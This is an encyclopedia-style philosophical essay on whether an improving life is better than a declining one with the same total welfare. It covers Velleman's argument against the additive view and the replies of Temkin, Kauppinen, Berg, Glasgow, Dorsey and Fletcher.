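# Velleman's shape of a life: is an improving life better than a declining one with the same total welfare?

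## The two lives and the argument against adding up welfare

In the philosophy of well-being, the problem of the shape of a life is whether the order of good and bad times affects how well a life goes for the person living it. The standard example comes from J. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991), which compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, goes through setbacks in early adulthood, and arrives at success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a happy childhood and early triumphs, runs into disasters in midlife, and ends in a miserable old age. Velleman supposes that the two contain the same amount of well-being, so that every moment in one has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other. He thinks most people would still call the rising life better, though he offers no survey. If they are right, how well a life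 goes is not the sum of how well its moments go.

Momentary well-being, which some authors call "synchronic welfare", is how well a person is doing at a particular time. Lifetime well-being is how well the person's whole life goes for them. Some authors also use "diachronic welfare" for well-being over any period longer than a moment, including a whole life. All of these terms concern what is good for the person. A life can be admirable, or make a gripping biography, and still go badly for the person living it. When Velleman calls the rising or "uphill" life better than the falling or "downhill" one, he means that it is better for the person who lives it.

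The additive view holds that lifetime well-being equals the sum of momentary well-being. Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, calls this the straightforward answer to how the two are related. The equation can be applied in either direction: a person could score the moments and add them up, or could judge the whole life first and then divide its value among the moments. Velleman rejects the equation in both directions. He allows that the two quantities might coincide, though ordinarily by accident. He grants one exception, a life spent entirely semiconscious and inactive, with hardly any story to it, which may be exactly as good as the sum of its moments.

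Temporal neutrality is the separate claim that when a good or bad time occurs does not in itself affect how much it contributes to a life. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, illustrates it with an ordinary case of prudence, preventive dental care, which people put up with now for the sake of a greater good later. Anyone who accepts the additive view must also accept neutrality, because a sum is the same in any order. But someone can accept neutrality without the additive view, for example by measuring a life by its average level of welfare. Brink thinks a neutral person could even believe that an upward course is itself good for a life, and put the good things late for that reason, while still caring equally about every part of the life. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life’s Shape*, reads the principle more strictly and counts a basic preference for rising lives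 as a violation of it. On either reading, the additive view is more open to objection than neutrality, because it implies that nothing besides the moments contributes to a life's value.

### The case in numbers

Larry Temkin (2008), in *Aggregation within Lives*, argues that adding up welfare sometimes fails within a single life as well as across many lives. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), which Dorsey quotes, he divides a life into five periods of twenty years and gives each a level of well-being.

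| Life | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 250 |
| Downhill | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 250 |
| Downhill with a slightly better end | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 12 | 252 |

The last row is a stronger objection to adding up welfare than the tie above it. An additive theorist could dismiss a tie by saying that comparisons between lives are rough and a slight preference either way means little. But two extra points in a wretched old age give the declining life the higher total, so the theorist has to say that it is the better one to have. Someone who disagrees need not think that shape outweighs everything else, only that two points are too few to make up for the decline. If every period of the downhill life gained ten points, it would total 300 with the same slope, and a person who cares about shape might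 well prefer it to the uphill life's 250.

Averaging welfare instead of adding it does not help. Both lives average 50 per period, and the downhill life with the better end averages 50.4, so the ranking does not change. Raibley notes in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* that averaging views ignore order. Any other rule that considers only the five levels, and not when they occur, must also rank the two lives equally, because they contain the same five levels. Raibley also mentions the extreme view that only the highest point of a life counts, which gives each life a 90. So if the uphill life is better, every rule that ignores order is wrong, including addition, the best-known one.

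The argument depends on the numbers measuring well-being itself. A version with equal amounts of money, pleasure or success would prove much less, because the same prize or fame may do a person more good at sixty than at twenty. As Velleman points out, an additive theorist can accept this by giving the later prize a larger number and adding as before. The two lives challenge the additive view only if their welfare levels already include any effect of age on the value of success or the pain of failure.

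The stipulation also leaves open what well-being consists in. In *The Narrative Calculus*, Kauppinen (2014) suggests happiness, the satisfaction of desires, the exercise of human potential and the achievement of goals as things one might hold equal, and the puzzle remains whichever one picks. Hersch and Weltman think the slope as such makes no difference. In *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, they make the totals equal by giving two lives the same stages in opposite orders. They compare Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who ages in reverse, with a Button who ages normally. The stages are worth 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units, so each life totals 52.

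### Whether people accept the stipulation

Readers may not imagine equal totals even when told to assume them. Those who prefer the uphill life may tacitly assume that the highs and lows of maturity are more extreme than those of childhood. In Temkin's units, suppose a reader takes the blissful old age as 100 instead of 90 and the miserable one as 0 instead of 10. The uphill life then totals 260 and the downhill life 240, so the additive view also favors the uphill life and the preference doesn't count against that view. Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?* describes this as the standard reply from defenders of adding up, who grant that the uphill life seems better but attribute this to a failure to hold the totals constant.

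Velleman doubts that the preference comes from such a subconscious assumption. People do not generally believe that the best retirement is better than the best childhood, or that misery in old age is worse, at its worst, than misery in youth. He thinks that people asked why they prefer the uphill life would say that getting better is preferable to getting worse, other things being equal. This reply is only partly convincing, because the reasons people would give are weak evidence about assumptions they do not know they are making. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano similarly argue that the preference comes from playing down the advantages of early success and playing up those of late success.

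A better test is whether the preference fades once people concentrate on the stipulation that total welfare is equal. Kauppinen reports that his does not. Even when he carefully keeps the totals equal and thinks only about what is good for the person, he would still want the uphill life for somebody he cares about. This makes simple inattention a less likely explanation, but it is one philosopher's testimony and can't rule out a bias that survives careful attention.

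### How much the preference has to prove

Velleman claims only that it is reasonable to entertain the judgement that the uphill life is better, even for people who end up rejecting it. The additive view would rule that judgement out in advance. Other patterns would also support his argument. In a note he allows that a person may have reason to prefer a life of great joys and sorrows to one of unbroken contentment with the same total, or the other way round, and he cites the economist Amartya Sen as favouring equality between the moments of a life. A life with a steady 50 in each of Temkin's periods also totals 250. The additive theorist therefore has to call the steady, rising and falling lives equally good, and to deny that their patterns could give anyone a reason to choose between them.

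As it stands, Velleman's modest claim probably doesn't refute the additive view, because people can reasonably entertain judgements that turn out to be impossible. A mathematician can have good grounds for a conjecture that somebody later disproves, and the disproof rules it out as completely as the additive view rules out a difference between the two lives. But the claim does seem to establish that the additive view isn't true by definition. If "a good life" meant "a large sum of good moments", then anyone who granted the equal totals and still called the uphill life better would be contradicting themselves, like someone who agrees that two bags weigh the same and insists that one is heavier. The preference doesn't sound contradictory, even to those who think it mistaken.

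This leaves the additive view as a substantive theory that could be true even though sensible people doubt it. To refute it, a critic needs an actual reason to favour one pattern of welfare over another with the same total. The reason may be weak, and it may favour either the improving life or the declining one. So the additive theorist has a lot to explain away, but the critic needs at least one such preference to be correct, not just reasonable.

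### A good childhood in the bank

Velleman borrows a second argument from the philosopher Connie Rosati. If lifetime well-being is a sum, each good year raises the minimum total the life can end with, and each bad year lowers the maximum. A happy childhood is then well-being "in the bank", safe from anything that happens later, and an unhappy one is a permanent loss. Velleman finds this hard to believe. Someone who has read the opening chapters of a biography knows how well the subject's first fifteen years went, but does not conclude that those years limit how well or badly the whole life can turn out.

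Temkin's figures show how large the effect would be. Suppose that no period can score below 0 or above 100.

| Periods completed | Uphill life: total so far | Final totals still possible | Downhill life: total so far | Final totals still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10–410 | 90 | 90–490 |
| 2 | 40 | 40–340 | 160 | 160–460 |
| 3 | 90 | 90–290 | 210 | 210–410 |
| 4 | 160 | 160–260 | 240 | 240–340 |

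The additive view does imply that the person whose life declines has secured 240 points by the age of eighty, and that no disaster in the last twenty years of life can take them away. Velleman objects to this implication.

The early rows are less damaging to the additive view. After a childhood at 10, the total can still reach 410, far more than in either of the two lives, and after a childhood at 90 it can stop at 90. Velleman writes that a life could be "forever spoiled or saved by its initial segment", which is too strong for numbers like these. An additive theorist can say that readers of biographies sense no limits after three chapters because the limits are still so far apart. The welfare already accumulated also seems less secure if later periods can have negative welfare. On a scale from −100 to 100 per period, a childhood at 90 is compatible with a final total of −310.

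The additive theorist can also object to denying the limits. Take two people who score a perfect 100 in every period after the first, one after a childhood at 10 and the other after a childhood at 90. Their totals are 410 and 490. If the life with the miserable childhood is no worse than the other, then twenty years of misery did nothing to lower its value, which is at least as hard to accept as the image of the bank. Velleman can reply that he denies only that early misfortune *necessarily* lowers the value of a life, and he can agree that it often does. But the dispute is then about whether later events can ever fully make up for early misfortune, and the thought about biographies doesn't settle that. For this reason, the argument from childhood seems the weaker of the two.

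Rosati raised a difficulty for Velleman's argument. People sometimes regret having come late to a career or a relationship, as though the delay had permanently reduced the value of their lives, which is what the additive view would lead one to expect. Velleman replies that such people regret the delay in taking up something that now gives their life its theme, so their regret is about the life's story and not about how well off they were when young. This fits a woman who enjoyed her twenties and still wishes she had started painting then, but it is less clear that the reply defeats the additive explanation. If she is happier painting than she ever was before, starting twenty years earlier might have given her twenty better years, and she can regret the missing well-being without any thought of a story.

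### Earlier doubts about the sum

Philosophers before Velleman had doubted that the value of a life is the sum of the welfare in it. According to Raibley, Franz Brentano held in the nineteenth century that an uphill life is better than a downhill one because it improves. C. I. Lewis, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), suggested that striving and achieving have their value only in relation to each other, though Velleman finds it difficult to separate this from Lewis's idea that memory and anticipation affect the experiences themselves. Velleman's nearest predecessor is Michael Slote, whose "Goods and Lives" (1982) compares a politician who reaches power late, after years without it, with one who gains the same office young and then loses it for good. Slote explained the preference for the late success by its timing, whereas Velleman explains it by the story to which the success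 belongs. John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter, in "Death and Well-Being" (1990), also rejected adding up welfare, but held that the pattern of momentary well-being over time fixes the value of a life, so that two people who are equally well off at every age must have equally good lives. Velleman disagrees, because one person's later good fortune may redeem earlier suffering while the other's does not.

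## Velleman's explanation: events take their value from the life story

Slote used a general rule to explain the preference for the politician who reaches power late. Under this rule, what happens late in a life automatically carries more weight when people judge how good the life was. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman agrees that this man seems more fortunate than the one who succeeds young and then loses office, but he rejects the rule.

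Such a rule could, for example, multiply the welfare in Temkin's five periods by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, in that order. The uphill life then scores 300 and the downhill life 200, so the rule ranks them as most people do, using only the level of welfare in each period and when the period comes. Kauppinen objects that people also prefer an improving year to a declining one, which a few months' difference in age can hardly explain.

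Velleman tests the rule by removing all information except the timing. One of the politicians can have ten years of political success in either his thirties or his fifties, but he knows neither his present age nor anything else about his life. He must not know his age, because a man in his forties might prefer the later decade simply because it is still ahead of him. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent, or would have at most a weak and unstable preference. The strong preference returns only when he learns that the later decade would complete a slow rise and the earlier one would come just before a sudden decline.

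The politician's indifference is a plausible guess, though Slote could insist that a man who thought harder would choose his fifties. It suggests that people care about the trend in their welfare rather than the dates. It doesn't yet show that the story matters, because someone who would rather be rising than falling may simply care about the direction. To show that, Velleman needs to compare lives in which welfare follows the same curve but the stories differ.

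### Three pairs of lives

Velleman uses an event's "meaning" to refer to its role in the life story, which depends on what comes before and after it. An election victory may end years of frustration or be the last success before ruin, and the winner can be equally well off that night in either case. Velleman holds that momentary well-being depends only on the moment, so later events can change what the victory contributes to the winner's lifetime well-being but not how well off he was at the time. Similarly, a happy adulthood can make up for a wretched youth, even though the person was still badly off when young.

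In the first pair of cases, a politician toils for years before his fortunes rise. In one version he wins an election, and in the other he wins the lottery and retires young. Suppose his momentary well-being rises by the same amount in both, so that a graph of his welfare would look the same. Velleman thinks the two successes may still add different amounts to the value of his life, because the election win rewards his toil and shows it was worthwhile, whereas the lottery win makes it unnecessary.

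In the second pair, one person suffers a tragedy and learns something from it, while another suffers the same tragedy and then learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. On the additive view, both lessons offset the loss equally, so a person urged to learn from a tragedy could reasonably answer that he would rather read a book. Velleman thinks this misses the point of learning from misfortune, but he admits that the point is puzzling. The lesson turns the tragedy into a means to something good, and a means adds no value to its end. If it did, people ought to pursue their goals by the longest possible route to gain extra value. He answers that the lesson changes the tragedy's place in the life story. The tragedy was just as bad at the time, but it has become part of the person's progress, which redeems it instead of merely compensating for it.

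Velleman rejects two simpler explanations of why people value learning from their misfortunes. One is that lessons from one's own mistakes are especially useful because one is likely to repeat them. But people also value learning from freak accidents, and from mistakes they will never have the chance to repeat. The other is that learning brings peace of mind, but forgetting the misfortune would bring it just as well.

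In the third pair, a person has ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happy ones. In one life, the couple repair the marriage, and the person comes to see the bad decade as the foundation of their happiness. In the other, the person divorces, immediately remarries happily, and regards the decade as a dead loss. Velleman supposes that the person is equally well off in both lives on any given day, but he still thinks the first life may be better. He thinks it would also be better than a dead loss if the failed marriage taught lessons that helped the second one succeed.

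A rival explanation is that the repaired marriage fulfils the desire to be happy with the first spouse, which the divorce leaves unfulfilled. Velleman answers by supposing that throughout the bad decade the person also longed, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending then fulfils one of the two desires and frustrates the other, and Velleman still prefers the ending in which the efforts pay off. The philosopher Peter Railton pointed out that this leaves out a third desire, for a life in which one's efforts pay off. Velleman replied that people's preference for such a life does not depend on imagining that they would have that desire while living it.

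The added desire is hard to accept as described. If somebody works at a marriage for ten years and does nothing about a wish to leave, we would naturally infer that they wanted the marriage more. A desire theorist could also give more weight to desires that people organise their lives around, and so agree with Velleman about the case without appealing to stories.

Velleman can also explain why middle age may seem to matter more than youth, without giving extra weight to goods that come later in life. Almost any youth could be the beginning of a good life, because most of the events that will determine its meaning are still to come. By middle age, a person has a particular story to continue, and there may be only a few good ways to continue it. People therefore take more care over middle age, and they can easily mistake this care for a sign that those years count for more.

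### Second-order goods

Velleman calls the value of a life a second-order good, meaning a valuable state of affairs that consists in some fact about other goods. Some second-order goods add no value of their own. For example, the fact that a person has received something good is not a further benefit to them. If it were, having that benefit would be yet another benefit, and so on without end. A second-order good is irreducible if it has value beyond that of the goods it involves. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman uses the example of a just distribution to distinguish weak and strong irreducibility.

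Suppose two people share 100 units of some benefit. Someone who equates justice with equal shares will think a split of 50 and 50 better than one of 80 and 20, although the total is the same. The value of the just division is then only weakly irreducible, because it goes beyond the total but can still be worked out from the two shares. Someone who thinks justice depends on desert needs to know more than the shares. A split of 80 and 20 may be just if the person with the larger share did most of the work, but unjust if the other person did. The value of a just division is then strongly irreducible, because the quantities of benefit don't determine it.

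Slote's weighted total makes the value of a life only weakly irreducible, as does Bigelow, Campbell and Pargetter's view that the pattern of momentary well-being determines that value. On any such view, the value of a life is a function of the ordered list of the person's momentary levels of well-being, so two lives with the same list must have the same value. But the election life and the lottery life can share a list, say 20, 20, 20, 80, 80. If one of them is better, no such view can be right about both. More complicated weights don't help, because the list doesn't include whether the toil led to the success.

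Direction as such therefore does not matter to Velleman, since both lives rise by the same amount at the same time. An upward trend is usually a sign of a story in which struggle leads to success. Kauppinen nevertheless classes Velleman's view as a hybrid that also gives weight to order, and Velleman does write that the trend partly determines a benefit's meaning. But the trend still matters because of the meaning it gives to events, so the reading on which direction does not matter in itself fits his explanation better. That reading also leaves him open to Joshua Glasgow's objection that meaningless gains seem to count too.

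Velleman thinks there may be some turns in a life's story that no amount of momentary well-being can make up for. With the weights used above, by contrast, the downhill life would catch up with the uphill one if its childhood were worth 290 instead of 90, so a declining life could still be good if it started high enough. Velleman sees some wisdom in Solon, the Athenian statesman who refused to call King Croesus happy without knowing how his life would turn out.

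This does not follow from strong irreducibility alone. Suppose that the value of a life is its total plus a bonus of 30 points if effort leads to success. Nobody could compute that value from the list of levels, yet 31 extra points of ordinary well-being would still make the lottery life better. Velleman also argues that people live both from moment to moment and with a view of their whole lives, and that neither point of view overrides the other. They therefore have separate interests in being well off at particular times and in having a good life. But separate interests can still trade off, as when somebody gives up a pleasant evening to finish a degree.

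### Prudence, death and animals

Philosophers have traditionally described imprudence as an irrational preference for benefits that are close in time. Velleman suggests that it may instead be too much concern with momentary benefits, whenever they occur. On this view, a person who balanced present and future pleasures perfectly could still be imprudent if they ignored the kind of life that resulted, while taking a smaller benefit now over a larger one later could be prudent if it made for a better life.

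Kauppinen quotes Ben Bradley, who asks why prudence should be about the whole life at all, since a person who chooses the best available future hardly seems imprudent. Kauppinen answers with an imaginary Martin Luther King who uses his fame to make money in 1966, opens a segregated civil rights theme park, and has a somewhat more pleasant last three years than the real King. Kauppinen thinks it would be sound prudential advice to tell this man not to tarnish his achievements. But the theme park also harms the civil rights movement, so it's difficult to judge the advice purely as advice about the man's own good.

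Velleman compares deciding when to die to deciding how to end a story, rather than to deciding when to cash in one's chips. On his view, a patient may rationally accept death with a few good weeks still to come, or rationally want to live on with only hardship ahead. The claim about living on is easier to accept, because most theories of well-being can explain why time to finish a piece of work or make peace with a relative would be worth some hardship. The claim about accepting death is true only if the ending of the story can outweigh weeks of well-being that the patient would have had.

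Velleman's most surprising conclusion is that a cow's life as a whole has no value for the cow, so an early death does not harm it. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as persisting through time, so it can't care about having two good days instead of one. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. The cow can care about each day as it comes, but Velleman argues that adding up the value of those days is itself a judgement about value, and that nothing in the cow's point of view supports counting two equally good days as exactly twice as good as one. He concludes that the cow's good moments don't add up to anything, "not even to zero". A person, by contrast, can care about their life story, and death can spoil it.

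This is hard to believe about suffering. If a vet must let a cow suffer either an hour of pain or a month of it, the hour seems obviously better for the cow, but on Velleman's view neither is better for the cow overall. He can reply that every moment of pain is bad for the cow when it comes, and that people have their own reasons to prevent as many such moments as they can. But then the vet's reason for choosing the hour is no longer that it is better for the cow. Kauppinen, more moderately, thinks that a dog's life can go better or worse for the dog, but that an unhappy puppyhood followed by a happy adulthood is no better than the reverse if the satisfactions are equal. If he is right, the additive view could be true of most animals but not of people.

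### Which stories are good for the person

Velleman's examples do not amount to a general account of what makes a life story good for the person living it. Kauppinen tries to supply one. What matters to him is the connections that actually hold between events, whether or not anyone tells the story or thinks of their life as one. He takes stories to be about people pursuing goals, and proposes a formula for the value that each event has as part of the story:

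*narrative value = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which the person deserves to succeed*

Adding up these values gives the narrative value of the whole life. An event may contribute to a goal that the person adopts only later, and an event that hinders a goal counts against the story. People deserve success, in a non-moral sense, to the extent that they use their own abilities in pursuing it. Kauppinen imagines a rice farmer who only puts out a sack of grain. Ducks scatter it, a neighbour's cows fertilise it and the rain waters it, so the harvest adds little to the farmer's story. Because the factors are multiplied, successfully counting blades of grass is worth little too, however hard the person works at it. Kauppinen grants that nobody can assign exact numbers to the factors, and offers the formula as a rough guide for comparing lives.

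The formula favours Slote's late success only if we assume more, for example that the politician's early struggles helped him to succeed or made the success more deserved. In the marriage pair, the painful arguments and the counselling contribute to later happiness only if the couple stay together. Elizabeth Harman suggested a harder case, in which one gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance and another through the reverse, and neither does anything to cause the change. Kauppinen agrees that the first life still seems preferable, and speculates that people who identify with a group share in its successes and failures. But if a man can share in a success to which he contributed nothing, desert matters much less than the formula suggests.

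In *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?* (2023), Berg doubts that good lives need this kind of structure. In one of her examples, Tasha joins a colleague's bowling league, works at her game and becomes good enough to consider turning professional. Doing so would complete a story of effort and reward. If she stays an amateur, she keeps her job, her teammates and a game without much pressure. Berg doesn't say which Tasha should choose. She argues that the benefits of staying an amateur don't depend on a narrative arc, so a theory based on such arcs will undercount them.

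Berg then compares two whole lives. Andy starts on the docks, rises to lead the national longshoremen's union, and helps get a workers' rights bill through Congress. Crystal moves between social work, making coffee and selling cars, takes up and drops many interests, and has a series of generally happy relationships. Andy's life makes the better story, but Berg denies that it is clearly the better life, because Crystal's has adventure, novelty and spontaneity that his lacks.

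Berg argues that strict standards for a good story undervalue too many good lives, while almost any life can meet standards loose enough for Crystal, so that ordinary goods such as happiness and success fully explain why the life is good. Rosati (2010) had raised a similar doubt in *Narrative and Personal Good*. A pianist's success may "mean" that her years of practice paid off, but that is only to say that she achieved something valuable through sustained effort, which other theories of well-being already count. Rosati does think that telling one's own story can be good for a person, especially after a failure, by supporting a sense of worth and direction, but this benefit comes from the act of telling.

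Kauppinen describes life as a chain of chapters, in which earlier projects can help later ones without a single plot or aim running through them all. In reply to Berg, he accepts that trying to live a good story is a poor way to make decisions, but says this doesn't count against the claim that a good story makes a life better. He also points out that Andy and Crystal differ in much more than structure. To isolate the value of structure, he imagines two Crystals who have the same jobs and do them equally well. He thinks the one who uses what she learns in one job in the next is better off than the one who relies on talent and carries nothing over.

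He seems right about the method. A good life without much of a story shows that a story isn't necessary, but a story could still add value. His example of the two Crystals is less decisive. If they are equally skilled and equally happy, it isn't obvious what the second is missing, and a reader who prefers the first may be assuming that she understands her work more deeply. Berg accepts that narrative structure may be valuable for some people, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much it matters and for whom.

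Other philosophers accept that shape can matter but think the story is only a sign of what makes it matter. Clark, in *Narrative, Self-Realization, and the Shape of a Life*, argues that literary connections such as irony and poetic justice belong to the telling of a life and not to the life itself. This is a good objection to theories that require a storyteller, but a weaker one to Kauppinen's, since his connections hold whether or not anyone describes them. Clark thinks a life's shape matters because of how the person's capacities develop, as an acorn grows into an oak. Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, uses growth to explain why people prefer the life of a pauper who becomes king to that of a king who becomes a pauper, and denies that redemption is valuable. Masny (2022), in *Wasted Potential*, appeals to what people could have achieved. Suppose a philosopher writes articles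 worth 90, 60 and 30 when he could have kept producing 90s. He falls short by a total of 90 points, while a philosopher whose ability and work both grow from 30 to 90 wastes nothing. Masny thinks Velleman's account misses such cases, since the second philosopher's life can seem better even if neither learned from mistakes or turned past efforts into success. Masny's own explanation works only if the first philosopher kept his ability. If it faded, as an athlete's does, he wasted nothing either, and Masny accepts that early success is then no tragedy.

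## Is improvement good in itself?

Velleman's comparison of an election winner and a lottery winner suggests that the same rise in welfare can be worth more with one story than with another. It can't show that a rise is worth nothing without a story, because both lives contain the rise. This leaves open two claims, which Fletcher calls the strong and weak versions of "Uphill is Better". On the strong version, a rise in momentary well-being always adds value to a life, other things being equal. On the weak version, it does so only in some lives, where the events behind the rise are related in the right way.

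Both versions concern what a rise is worth apart from its effects. The momentary levels already include any hope that improvement brings.

### The loss/gain account

Joshua Glasgow defended the strong claim in 2013. On his loss/gain account, a fall in momentary well-being is itself bad for a person and a rise is itself good, apart from how well off the person is before and after. In a passage that Dorsey quotes, Glasgow describes Dora, who loses someone she loves. He says that the loss and the sadness that follows are bad for her, and that it is also bad for her to be so much worse off than she used to be. On this account, the rise adds a good to the uphill life and the fall adds a bad to the downhill life.

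Glasgow appeals to how people feel about losses, which they regret and which can leave them hopeless. This evidence is weaker than it looks because those feelings lower momentary well-being, where an additive theorist will already count them. A better test is a fall that causes no distress. Dorsey compares O. J. Simpson, the American football star who lost his reputation after a murder trial and later went to prison for burglary, with the invented J. O. Nospmis, who goes to prison young and ends up as an admired basketball coach and broadcaster. Even if Simpson has let the past go and minds only about being in jail now, Dorsey thinks Nospmis's life has something good in it that Simpson's lacks. But he attributes this to the life's story, so the case doesn't yet favour Glasgow.

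Glasgow tries to exclude the effect of a life's story by comparing two versions of a person's last year, one improving and one declining, in which later events don't change the meaning of earlier ones. He prefers the improving year and concludes that even meaningless gains have value.

Glasgow also has a reason for keeping his account separate from Velleman's. Philosophers who argue that only the story matters often vary the story and the direction together. In "Meaningfulness and Time" (2012), Kauppinen compares a life that improves in superficial ways through luck with one that declines because noble efforts fail, and judges the second better. Glasgow can agree, because a meaningful story may outweigh a downward trend. He accepts that narrative structure can add value to a life but denies that it is the whole explanation. He has the better argument here, because a critic who wants to show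 that direction doesn't matter has to vary the direction while keeping the story the same.

Frances Kamm holds a similar view. In "Rescuing Ivan Ilych" (2003), in a passage that Fletcher quotes, she writes that inclines are better than declines even when the amount of redemption is the same. One reason she offers is that a decline emphasises how vulnerable the good things in life are, whereas for someone who ends at a high point, only death, and not life itself, ends the good. Of her reasons, *It's Not the Slope that Matters* finds most compelling the point that as a declining life goes on, its total good grows but the good per unit of time shrinks. In Temkin's downhill life, the running total climbs from 90 to 250 while the average per period drops from 90 to 50.

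Hersch and Weltman answer that a life can begin to improve halfway through without sloping upwards overall. If the downhill life recovered after its third period, it would run 90, 70, 50, 70, 90. That is clearly better than continuing to 30 and 10, but the obvious reason is that it contains 370 units instead of 250. The larger total explains why recovery is good, but it can't explain a preference between the original two lives, whose totals are equal. Still, Kamm's point about averages doesn't give her view much independent support. The uphill life's average rises from 10 to 50, where the downhill life's average also ends, so anyone who prefers a rising average already prefers the rising life.

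Glasgow returned to the subject in "Value in the Mere Shape of Episodes" (2024). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the chapter defends, against roughly a decade of criticism, the view that things getting better is itself good for us.

### Dorsey's relational view and its four tests

Dorsey is one of those critics, and his relational view supports only the weak claim. He thinks an upward shape has "signatory" value, meaning that it is a sign of something valuable but has no value of its own. It usually indicates that the events of a life belong together in a valuable way, for example as parts of a successful long-term project. Nospmis's rise is a sign that she turned a bad beginning into a fine career. The relations need not be narrative, so Dunkle's proposal that upward lives reveal growth could also fit Dorsey's view. Dorsey also thinks his view is compatible with the additive view,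 but that is a separate question from whether improvement is good in itself.

He offers four pairs of cases that differ in direction but not in any important relation between events. If improvement were good in itself, the improving case in each pair would have to be better.

The first pair of cases is a lost weekend and a found weekend. In the lost weekend, Dorsey has a great time watching football with a friend on Friday but drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and recovers slightly on Sunday. In the found weekend, he has drunk too much on Thursday, so he feels terrible on Friday, slightly better on Saturday, and has his great time on Sunday. Dorsey denies that the found weekend is better. Glasgow accepts that it is. This isn't a large concession, because Dorsey himself says the order makes "very little difference", and the loss/gain account requires only a small difference.

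Fletcher suggests another answer, that an ending can matter to a whole without mattering to its parts. Readers give special weight to the end of a novel but not to the end of each chapter. Dorsey had anticipated something like this and imagined people who exist only from Friday to Sunday, so that the weekend is their whole life. He still sees no difference in value between an improving life of this kind and a declining one, but Fletcher does, though he admits such lives are hard to think about.

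In the second pair, two people spend their entire lives attached to machines that stimulate the brain's pleasure receptors. One machine starts at zero and increases the pleasure slightly twice a year, while the other starts high and decreases it at the same rate, so the totals match. Dorsey asks how the timing of such bare pleasure could matter. Glasgow, who discussed an earlier version of this case, has the opposite intuition and suspects that the unreality of life in a machine distorts people's judgement.

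Fletcher objects that both lives contain only pleasure. He thinks that if they also contained pain, it would seem worse for the pain to come at the end. That may be true, but it doesn't explain away the original reaction. If a rise is good in itself, a rise from 0 to 100 should be as good as one from −50 to 50. The machines are probably the hardest of the four tests for the loss/gain account, because the change is large and lasts a lifetime.

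In the third, much less dramatic pair, two people are equally and steadily successful, and each drinks a glass of red wine every week. Over the years, one comes to enjoy it slightly less and the other slightly more, but their total enjoyment is the same. Dorsey finds it implausible that the first has the worse life. Glasgow's general answer to small changes, which applies here, is that tiny gains and losses do affect well-being, but the effect can be too small to notice. Nobody should expect a clear intuition about a difference of that size.

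Dorsey takes his last pair from professional sport. Jack McKeon never played in baseball's major leagues, managed teams with moderate success for decades, and won the World Series with the Florida Marlins in 2003, in his seventies. John Riggins, a star fullback in American football, scored his most famous touchdown in the Super Bowl at thirty-three and later became a sports broadcaster. Dorsey assumes that McKeon's life rises and Riggins's falls, and says that this gives no reason at all to favour McKeon's. Each man's peak came at the age that suited his project. The comparison is a good argument against ranking the two men by slope alone, but they differ in so many ways that a small reason in McKeon's favour would be very hard to detect.

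### Very short lives and deliberately worse childhoods

Fletcher thinks both sides are wrong. He has one objection to narrative views and another to both kinds of view. The first concerns lives too short to have much of a story. He begins with a person who has a deprived childhood, an acceptable youth and early triumphs, and then dies through bad luck. The same life in reverse order seems worse. A narrative theorist could reply that even these years leave room for effort and reward, so Fletcher turns to children with conditions that kill them very young. It still seems better to him for such a life to improve than to decline, and neither long-term projects nor redemption can explain why.

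A defender of the relational view can deny the intuition and say of a young child what Kauppinen says of a dog, that the order of good and bad times makes no difference. That is uncomfortable, though, since few parents would be indifferent between their child's life ending with a month of pain and then a month of comfort, and its ending with the same two months in reverse.

Fletcher's other objection is based on the fact that we can make a life slope upwards by worsening its beginning as well as by improving its later part. In one example, parents expect their child to have a fairly good adult life whatever they do. They move from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town so that the childhood will be somewhat less good and the life will rise. In another, a young adult goes home early from parties and reads slightly less enjoyable books for the same purpose. Fletcher argues that if an uphill shape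 adds to lifetime well-being, there is some reason to do these things. He thinks there is none, and concludes that the shape adds nothing.

The natural reply is that there is a reason, but the lost well-being always outweighs it. Glasgow suggested such a limit, with the value of a slope always less than the difference between the levels of well-being at its two ends. Fletcher grants that this is coherent but finds it ad hoc. He also thinks that even an outweighed reason is implausible. He imagines a man who has lost all memory of the first half of his life. An investigator calls with the "good news" that those years were horrible, so his life has gone uphill. Fletcher sees nothing in this for the man to welcome.

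It is hard to tell by introspection whether a reason is absent or merely outweighed, so a variation on the phone call would be a better test. Suppose the investigator has learned that the forgotten years consisted of one good decade and one bad one, but not which came first. The total is the same either way, so there is no loss to outweigh the value of a rise. On the loss/gain account, the man should therefore hope that the bad decade came first. If he has no preference, that is better evidence against the strong claim than his reaction to the original call.

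Fletcher directs the objection at narrative views too, but defenders of those views need not accept its first premise. A dull childhood in Underwhelming Town makes the life improve over time without connecting the later years to the earlier ones. The child doesn't overcome the dullness or learn from it, and later comfort doesn't redeem pointless hardship. Liu's *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (2024) develops Velleman's suggestion that an improvement that redeems earlier hardship is better than one that merely follows it. The parents in Fletcher's example can promise their child only the second kind.

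A narrative theorist does face a revised version of the objection. Suppose the parents could arrange a hardship that the child would certainly overcome and learn from. They would have no reason to arrange it if redemption only cancels the harm that a misfortune does to a life, but they would have some reason if struggle followed by success is better than success alone. This second conclusion is far less strange than the move to Underwhelming Town, because many parents want their children to earn some of what they get.

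### The End of Life view

Fletcher himself thinks the uphill life is better because it ends well. According to his End of Life view, momentary well-being contributes more to lifetime well-being at the end of a life than at any other point. This resembles Slote's view that later goods count for more, except that Fletcher gives extra weight only to the end. On Fletcher's view, the uphill life is better in Velleman's comparison, and so is the rising life of a child who dies young.

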